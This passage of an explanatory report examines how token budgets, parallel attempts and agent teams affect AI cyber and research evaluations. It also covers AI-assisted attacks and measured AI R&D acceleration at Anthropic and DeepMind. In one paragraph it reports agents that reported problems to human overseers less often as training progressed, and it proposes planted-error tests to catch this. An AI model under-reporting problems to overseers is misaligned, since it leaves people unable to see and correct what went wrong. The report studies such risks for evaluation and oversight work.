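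METR doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability, though they would be more relevant where one mistake ruins the whole project. If an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model with an 80% chance of completing each step completes the attack about 11% of the time, while one with a 99% chance completes it about 90% of the time. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that they would have to be almost free of errors, because a benchmark in which 2% of the tasks are broken can't show that any model succeeds 99% of the time.

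## What more computing and parallel attempts change

For a model working alone, the deadline is usually a cap on tokens per attempt. When the model reaches the cap, the evaluator stops it and records a failure. An attacker with money can set a higher cap or run many attempts at once. A score of 30% therefore means little unless you know how much computing each attempt could use and how many attempts the model had.

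### Raising the cap

AISI and Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher cap, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

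Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling. At the same rate, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens, because each doubling adds more tokens than the one before.

AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on two simulated networks by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

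A fixed token cap lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs scales with human completion time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If a two-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task needs 10 to 20 million, and an agent capped at 2.5 million will fail it. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

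For frontier models, increasing the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon for hacking from about two hours to about 14. The longest task in AISI's earlier horizon study took people 12 hours, so the higher figure is probably an extrapolation. Progress also appears faster at the larger cap. The trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

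AISI attributes this to newer models gaining more from extra computing. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, only partly supports this explanation. It finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but finds no consistent trend in how much each token adds. Either way, a small cap understates a new model's abilities more than an old one's.

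Model rankings can also depend on how much time the models get. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 5 came close to the stronger Mythos 5 on two hacking benchmarks when both had two hours, but fell behind when they had six.

More computing helps only on some tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget above the typical range added 11.7 percentage points on research-level mathematics, but only 1.3 and 0.3 points on two software benchmarks, whose usual budgets are already large. On medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

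The effect of extra spending may also differ between attack and defence. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success rose with spending on an offensive benchmark but did not meaningfully improve on a defensive one. The defensive agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the key evidence. Two benchmarks are too few to conclude that cheap computing favours attackers, but the possibility is worth testing.

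### Three kinds of parallelism

A larger computing budget usually makes a single attempt take longer. A user who wants the result sooner can instead run several copies of the model at once. There are three ways to do this, and they have very different effects.

| What runs in parallel | Elapsed time for one task | Number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts at one task | No shorter than a successful attempt, but no waiting for retries | At most one, with a better chance of getting it |
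| One task split among several agents | Shorter, if the work can be divided | One |
| Many separate tasks or targets | Unchanged | Rises with the number of agents |

Suppose an agent takes two hours to attempt a task. Twenty attempts at the same task take 40 hours if run one after another and two hours if run in parallel. Four agents that divide the task well might finish it in one hour. Twenty agents on twenty different tasks could deliver twenty results in two hours, but the first result would arrive no sooner than if a single agent had worked on it alone.

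A defender who needs time to react should worry most about the second kind, and about the first if the attacker expects to need many tries. Attacking separate targets can increase the total harm even when no single attack is faster.

### Twenty attempts at 5% each

Evaluators often report repeated attempts as pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt at every task has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then:

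pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, twenty attempts give 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

But a 5% average can also come from a model that solves one task in five with a 25% chance per attempt, and never solves the rest. In that case:

pass@k = 0.2 × (1 − 0.75^k)

| Attempts per task | Every task at 5% | One task in five at 25%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% |
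| 100 | 99% | 20% |

The two models get the same score with one attempt, but after a hundred attempts the first has solved almost all the tasks, while the second has levelled off at a fifth. Copies of the second model fail on the same tasks because they all lack the same knowledge or make the same wrong assumption. An evaluator who ran each task once and put 5% into the first formula would overestimate the second model's pass@20 more than threefold.

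Success rates for each task would distinguish these cases, but only with many attempts per task. McFadyen and colleagues ran five per task under each set of conditions. A model that solves a task 25% of the time would fail all five attempts about 24% of the time, making the task look impossible.

Whether one long attempt is better than several short ones for the same number of tokens also depends on how correlated the failures are. In AISI's example, 50 million tokens are enough for one attempt with a 30% chance of success or 25 short ones with a 5% chance each. If the short attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 72% of the time. If the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and always fails the others, the chance stays at 5% after 25 attempts, and the long attempt is far better.

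McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison by dividing the same total budget between one attempt and ten.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one success in ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Expert questions across many subjects | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Software engineering | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Research-level mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% |

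The last three gains are small and appeared only near the largest budgets, since a short attempt at this kind of work is useless if it ends before the model makes progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. Three of them did worse on the mathematics benchmark with ten attempts than with one, though it had only twelve problems.

Splitting the token budget across several attempts hardly changes the score in software engineering. But ten parallel attempts, each with a tenth of the tokens, would finish in roughly a tenth of the time, and the score doesn't measure that saving.

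### Knowing which attempt worked

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, and leaves out the work of finding the right one. In hacking, finding it is often easy, because attackers know when they have gotten into a system. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, an early programming model whose success rate rose from nearly zero on the first try to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. In that setting, tests can identify a correct program.

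If nobody can recognise the right answer, twenty attempts may be no better than one. Suppose exactly one of twenty written plans would work. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 5% chance of success, the same as with a single attempt. If each plan takes two days to test, finding the right one by testing them in turn takes 21 days on average, even if the model produced all twenty in an hour. METR also cites research in which the usual ways of choosing among answers without an automatic check, such as taking the most common one, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

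Feedback helps a model during an attempt too. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly on the expert questions, scores rose by 25.2 percentage points if the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 if they didn't. A test that gives such feedback will overstate what an attacker can do on a task that provides none.

Failures can also have consequences that the formula omits. Suppose an intruder tries to break into a network up to twenty times, with a 5% chance of success each time, and each failure has a 10% chance of leading the defenders to lock the intruder out permanently. The chance of success is then 33%, instead of the 64% the formula gives. Pass@k is much better suited to attacks on a stolen file, which the attacker can work on in private, than to attacks on a network that a company is watching.

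### Several agents on one task

Dividing a task among agents can cut elapsed time, but the agents must spend some of their effort on coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same amount of computing. The best result was an 80.8% improvement on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of the question. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent scored above about 45%.

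These differences are in score, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is more useful for measuring time. On a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, a team of five agents scored 85.4% and a single agent 84.3%, and the team took a fifth of the time. Some of the speed advantage may come from the token caps, which were 10 million for the single agent and one million for each team member. The team was no faster on the easiest questions, while its median speed-up on the hard ones was about threefold.

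The gain was smaller when agents rebuilt computer programs from scratch. A team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent, but the scores converged near the end of the run. The bottleneck formula gives a factor of 1.8 if three agents can share two thirds of the work. In that case, no number of agents could finish the work more than three times as fast as one. This calculation is rough because it assumes coordination takes no time.

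Anthropic's teams of agents used more tokens than a single agent to reach the same score, so they saved time by spending more money. That may be why they did well at scores where Kim and colleagues, who held computing constant, found that teams hurt performance.

Training can help teams of agents save time. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as an organisation, with a lead agent that can bring in up to eight specialists. Across 12 benchmarks, the organisation matched the average score of a single agent using the same number of tokens in about a third of the time. It also matched eight independent attempts, with a selector to choose among them, in just over half the time, presumably because each independent agent had to do the whole task. But the organisation showed no gain on coding benchmarks, and organising two other models in the same way lowered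 their scores on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

These times, like Anthropic's, are calculated from token counts and standard processing speeds rather than measured directly. This makes the designs comparable but leaves out delays from busy servers, which someone running hundreds of agents might well encounter.

Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team that large can't report to one coordinator. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) expresses the limit as N × m ≤ W, where N is the number of agents, m is the length of each agent's message and W is the amount of text the coordinator can take in. If each message is 5,000 tokens long and the coordinator can take in 200,000 tokens, the limit is 40 agents. A larger team needs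 shorter messages or layers of management, and both lose information.

### People and agents given more time

METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts at time budgets of 2, 8 and 32 hours. The agents were ahead at 2 hours, but the humans gained more from extra time and were ahead at 32. Testing only at 2 hours would have suggested that the agents were better researchers, while a test at 32 hours alone would have missed how quickly they produced a decent result.

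Even then, how evaluators used the agents partly limited them. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, recalls that the RE-Bench team expected scores to level off as the agents got more attempts. A single long attempt usually did level off, but the best score from many short attempts kept rising as the team collected more data. This worked because agents could see their score on most tasks as they went, so picking the best attempt was easy.

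By July 2026, METR had begun to compare people and agents by money instead of hours. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. METR (2026) tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour.

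In six long runs, the agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR rechecked it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and had horizons in the thousands of dollars. Above that, the money was better spent on people, so the RE-Bench pattern still held on this problem. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of a contributor's time. The estimate is uncertain, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

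METR explains the pattern by comparing optimisation to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and a second copy of the agent can reach only those same apples, which are already gone. This is correlated failure again, on a task with a continuous score, and it explains why an agent that beats a person at a $1,000 budget doesn't achieve twice as much at $2,000.

On other tasks, agents now keep improving up to much larger budgets. AISI cites a benchmark in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding software that would take an engineer weeks, a task on which earlier models had failed. Whether agents start fast but soon get stuck therefore depends increasingly on the task. When agents beat people at every budget, there is no point at which people overtake them, and METR suggests dividing the human cost of reaching a given score by the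 agent's cost.

### What a parallelism score would report

None of these measures states how much finished work one person could get from a fleet of agents. A parallelism score could do so with three figures: completed tasks per day, per unit of cost and per supervising person. Under steady conditions, the first is:

completed tasks per day = chance of success × the smallest of (attempts the agents can make, attempts people can supervise, attempts the slowest shared step can handle)

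Suppose agents work around the clock, each attempt takes two hours and costs $10 in computing, and half of the attempts succeed. One supervisor works eight hours a day at $60 an hour.

| Agents | Supervision per attempt | Attempts per day | Completed tasks per day | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 12 | 6 | $50 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 32 | 16 | $50 |
| 20 | 15 minutes | 32 | 16 | $50 |
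| 20 | 3 minutes | 160 | 80 | $26 |

With only one supervisor, the number of completed tasks is also the number per supervisor. Going from three agents to twenty doesn't increase output until automatic checks cut supervision to three minutes, and then output rises fivefold. If every attempt also needed two hours on a single shared machine, the last row would fall from 80 completed tasks to 6. Each attempt takes two hours throughout, so these differences would not show up in elapsed time per task.

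Cost per success should be reported with the spending cap on each attempt, because it changes with the cap. Irregular calculates it as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI found that on hard tasks it first falls and then rises as the cap goes up, since very short attempts almost never succeed and a high cap allows more spending on attempts that have already gone wrong. An evaluator could report both the lowest cost per success and the highest success rate, since a criminal on a small budget would care about cost and a government about success rate.

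An average also doesn't show whether attempts tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker who tries 100 targets with a 5% chance at each will average five successes. If the outcomes are independent, more than ten successes occur only about 1% of the time. If all the targets run the same software and the agents' method works on all of them or none, there is a 95% chance of no successes and a 5% chance of 100. Correlation makes repeated attempts at one task less useful, but across many targets it makes a very large loss more likely. A parallelism score should therefore include the spread of daily results as well as their mean.

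The supervision figure is the easiest to get wrong, because a supervisor can handle more agents by checking less. Zarov and colleagues found that as training progressed, their agents kept refusing nearly all harmful actions but reported problems to human overseers less often in two of three test scenarios. Someone relying on such reports could supervise many agents and miss what went wrong. Evaluators could guard against this by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the supervisor catches when overseeing one, five and twenty agents.

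## What has been observed in real attacks and inside AI companies

Trials and benchmarks can't include real criminals or a whole AI company at work. Records of actual attacks and research cover both, but AI use in them wasn't randomly assigned, so they can show that something became faster or more frequent, but usually not how much of the change is due to AI.

### Faster attacks with familiar methods

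In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The Centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

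An evaluator who looked only for new techniques would have missed this change. But the Centre's point about good practice implies that the extra speed matters little against a well-protected company, where the attack still fails. It matters more against a company that takes weeks to repair a known flaw, because the repair is now more likely to come too late.

Persistence can matter as much as speed, because an attacker whose agents keep trying is more likely to succeed, even if no single attempt is faster.

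The Centre's assessment is a judgement, not a speed-up factor. Japan's privacy regulator has counts. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), it received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day against fewer than seven, so the rate rose at least sevenfold. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the number of reports depends on several things at once:

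reported breaches = attempts × share that succeed × share that victims notice × share that they report

AI could raise the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. News of a wave of attacks could also lead worried companies to check their systems more carefully and report more of the breaches they find. If attempts double, and companies become 1.5 times as likely to notice a breach and 1.5 times as likely to report it, the number of reports rises 4.5-fold. One flaw in widely used software can also cause hundreds of breaches in a week.

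Even a perfect count of breaches measures the scale of attacks, not how fast attackers work. A sevenfold increase could come from the same criminals working seven times as fast, or from seven times as many criminals working at the old speed.

### Timing the attackers

Security companies measure speed more directly, as the time between the release of a patch for a software flaw and the first known attack that uses the flaw. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that this time averaged 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and five days in 2023. The language models of 2023 could do little hacking by themselves, so most of that drop must have other causes. A further drop since then would not by itself be evidence of AI uplift.

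The interval can change even if attackers behave the same way. Suppose they first use a flaw on 30 June. The interval is 29 days if the software's maker published the repair on 1 June, but five days if it published on 25 June. Earlier publication therefore makes attackers look slower. Better monitoring makes them look faster, because investigators find the first attack sooner.

Faster patching can also shorten the average time to exploitation. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws after 2, 4 and 60 days, an average of 22 days. Companies then start installing every patch within a month, so the third attack is no longer worth making. The average falls to three days, even though the attackers are no faster and the companies are safer.

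An average time to exploitation omits the flaws that nobody exploited, so it has the same bias as timing only the people who finish a task. A completion curve would avoid this by showing the share of all published flaws that attackers had used after a day, a week and a month.

### Timing the defenders

How long attackers take is hard to interpret without knowing how long defenders take. A company is exposed from the day attackers can use a flaw until the day it installs the patch. In the four hypothetical cases below, time is counted from the day the flaw becomes public.

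| Case | Attackers ready | Company installs repair | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 10 | Day 14 | 4 |
| Only attackers get faster | Day 3 | Day 14 | 11 |
| Both get twice as fast | Day 5 | Day 7 | 2 |
| The company gets ahead | Day 3 | Day 2 | 0 |

Attackers are faster in all of the last three cases, but the company is worse off in only one. When both sides become twice as fast, the company's exposure halves. So when published figures show attackers getting faster, companies could be in either more or less danger.

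Average patching times can hide the companies most at risk. If nine companies install a patch on day 2 and a tenth takes 60 days, the average is about eight days, but attackers will concentrate on the tenth. Investigators would need the full range of patching times, as well as how long companies take to notice and remove intruders. RAND's exercises, like most hacking tests, had no defenders, so they couldn't measure any of these times.

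### Forty-five times the code

The published figures from companies' records of their own research measure very different things. Those for Anthropic range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 45. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the highest figure from a securities filing. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) relays informal estimates by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate how much of its research and development Claude leads under human supervision. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

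| Measure at Anthropic | Change |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer per day | Over 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter of 2026 |
| Staff's estimates of their own uplift | About 12 times |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August |
| Pace at which models improve on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier pace |

These figures can all be right, because code is only part of a researcher's work, and researchers' work is only part of what drives progress. A large increase in code therefore leads to a smaller increase in what researchers get done, and a still smaller increase in progress.

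Kwa worked through these steps for an earlier figure, the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls that figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. Kwa's simplest model is:

researcher's output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa estimates was about half. If AI speeds up only coding, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

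To get from researchers to the pace of research, Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = researchers' speed^0.55 × computing^0.45

Experiments need computing as well as people, so making researchers 2.8 times as productive raises the pace by a factor of only about 1.8 if their computing stays the same. With 45 as the input, the same two formulas give 6.7 for researcher productivity and 2.8 for the pace.

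Kwa's figure of 2.8 for researchers stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 under a wide range of assumptions about whether code can replace other work or is useful only alongside it. That stability is a mathematical accident of the number 8. At 45, the same range of assumptions gives anything from 3.7 to 12 for researchers, and from about 2 to 4 for the pace of research.

The code may also be worth less than it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the 45 by Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 reduces the pace from 2.8 to 2.4. Nobody would have bothered to write some of the remaining code by hand, like the Cadillac tasks that Cunningham and Whitfill describe. Kwa has seen colleagues build a tool to diagram every task in a project, and redo all of a project's statistics for a single check.

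Anthropic's figure for code rose about fivefold between the second quarter and the third, though the two figures use slightly different baselines. Research output is unlikely to have risen as much.

### How much faster people must work

Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, reasons backward from the pace of model improvement and asks how much faster researchers must be working if that pace doubles. Models improve through more computing power for training and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

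Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the researchers, they have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate of progress, since the square root of 9 is 3. Cotra's range for this speedup is four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement takes more work.

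Under Kwa's formula, a factor of only 3.5 would double the pace of research. Cotra's figure is higher mainly because it also accounts for training compute, which AI hasn't sped up, and for ideas getting harder to find. Both calculations rest on assumed exponents, so the staff's estimate of 12 is only weak evidence for Cotra's figure, though the two agree. The developers in METR's first study also believed AI had sped them up, but timing their work showed no speed-up.

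A tenfold speed-up of this kind is worth more than ten times as many staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one worth as much to a company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and often wait for each other.

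### Tasks that agents complete

OpenAI counts finished tasks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

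Doubling the share of tasks completed doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose tasks of this length take up 40% of a researcher's hours, and a task that an agent completes takes none of her time. The agents would have saved her 9% of her hours in March and 18% in October, raising her speed-up factor from 1.10 to 1.23. Time spent checking the agents' work would reduce these gains.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give agents. If researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the rate will understate the progress. If they learn to assign only tasks that agents do well, the rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

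OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That shows how heavily researchers rely on the agents, but not how much sooner they get results.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to estimate the overall pace of progress from inside Anthropic, which invited it to examine internal data and interview staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). About two and a half full-time staff worked on the project for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing used for training, staffing and employee surveys. It accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

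The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

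The change would have been harder for outsiders to see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Overall, METR judges the factor to be about 2, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

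The ratio also depends on the index's scale, as trends in time horizons do. The finding applies to tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, where models have improved most.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

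If AI is credited with 80% of a doubling in pace, its own speed-up factor is about 1.7. With an old pace of 1 and a new pace of 2, AI adds 0.8, so the pace without it would be 1.2, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. With the same 80% share, AI's factor would be about 1.2 if the true acceleration were 1.3, and about 2.1 if it were 3.

A new training method is one of the rival explanations. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, within METR's comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025.

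Suppose an index rises by 1 point a month before reasoning models and 2.5 points a month after them. If they arrive halfway through the comparison period, the average rise over that period is 1.75 points a month. Continued growth at 2.5 points a month would look like a 1.4-fold acceleration, even if AI had not helped with the research. METR may have evidence against this explanation, but readers can't check it because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

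Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public evidence therefore supports the estimate of the pace, but the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgement.

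Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, although its public statements sounded different. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a 2x speedup, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators.

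In September, Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. The true factor could still be slightly below or above 2, since the uncertainty is many times larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to its October report, covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organisational investment.

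By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have had newer results in mind, or his wording may have been looser than the report's. Both statements can also be true, because they make different comparisons.

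An index that rises at a steady rate means that progress is as fast as it was in the past, whereas uplift compares progress with what the same people would achieve today without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed by 30% because the easy ideas had run out, but AI made up the difference. The index would keep rising at its old rate, even though AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. Similarly, Anthropic's doubling could overstate AI's contribution if something else also sped up progress, or understate it if research was getting harder.

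Neither company runs a control group of researchers without AI, and their indexes may not be comparable. The difference between the indexes could therefore come from how much AI helps at each company or from what each company measured.

### Reviews before release

METR reviews some Anthropic models before their release, and during 2026 it shifted from asking whether AI could do the research to asking how much AI speeds it up. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also considered the company's staff survey weak evidence and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

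The June review of Claude Mythos 5 still assessed full automation. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

To assess Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks the company's AI research. METR had ten business days for its own tests, which included an open-ended research task with a written report and a low-budget version of the NanoGPT contest. This evidence can show a jump in ability, but none of it measures how long a researcher takes with and without the model.

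Three weeks later, in its review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) assessed whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. A company could answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second if the new model was much more useful than the ones its staff had used to build it.

METR's November review of Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) shows how much such assessments depend on what evaluators can access. METR used its own tests and information Anthropic had supplied by 23 September to conclude that the model was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but unlikely to automate AI research fully. The review refers readers to METR's eleven-week assessment for a broader view of the pace of progress.

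That longer access also changed METR's view of earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement in November, almost four months after mid-July. A measured change in the pace of research is more direct evidence of acceleration than a benchmark score, but measuring it takes months of faster research.

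## What time-based thresholds would look like

The threshold that METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed by mid-July is unusual because it is a ratio of times. Developers' thresholds for biology and hacking mostly describe what a model lets someone do, not how long it takes.

### Thresholds for weapons and hacking

A capability threshold can be defined by a new ability, a saving in time or cost, or faster progress in a whole field. Biological thresholds are mostly defined by a new ability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has a similar level, called High, for models that enable such people to create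 known threats. Neither sets a time limit, so someone who would succeed after five years with AI might count as much as someone who would succeed after five weeks.

Anthropic's second threshold, for novel weapons, covers a model that a well-funded team could use instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. The threshold is partly about cost, since a team with millions of dollars might have hired the specialist, but the policy doesn't compare prices or durations.

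Google DeepMind's thresholds are broader. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could do that by making new attacks possible or by making existing ones faster and more frequent. Time saved therefore counts in principle, but the framework sets no minimum for it.

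For hacking, OpenAI comes closest to a time threshold. A model reaches its High level by removing the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. This level concerns time and cost, though OpenAI doesn't say by what factor a model must reduce them. Its higher level, Critical, requires a new ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Google's hacking level again depends on added expected harm, and Anthropic's policy has no separate level for hacking.

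The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, lets developers set their own risk levels. For both weapons and hacking, it counts significantly lower barriers to entry as a risk, along with greater impact. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must define measurable levels in advance, based on what models can do, but they choose how much risk to accept. A developer could therefore use a speed-up factor as one of its levels, if it could measure the speed-up.

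California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in losses) and by what the model does, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon. The act requires large developers to publish their own capability thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The only time limits in these laws apply to companies, which must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

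### Ratios of time in AI research

At least Anthropic and OpenAI still use explicit ratios in their thresholds for AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the phrase meant doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

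The July version no longer names those years. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

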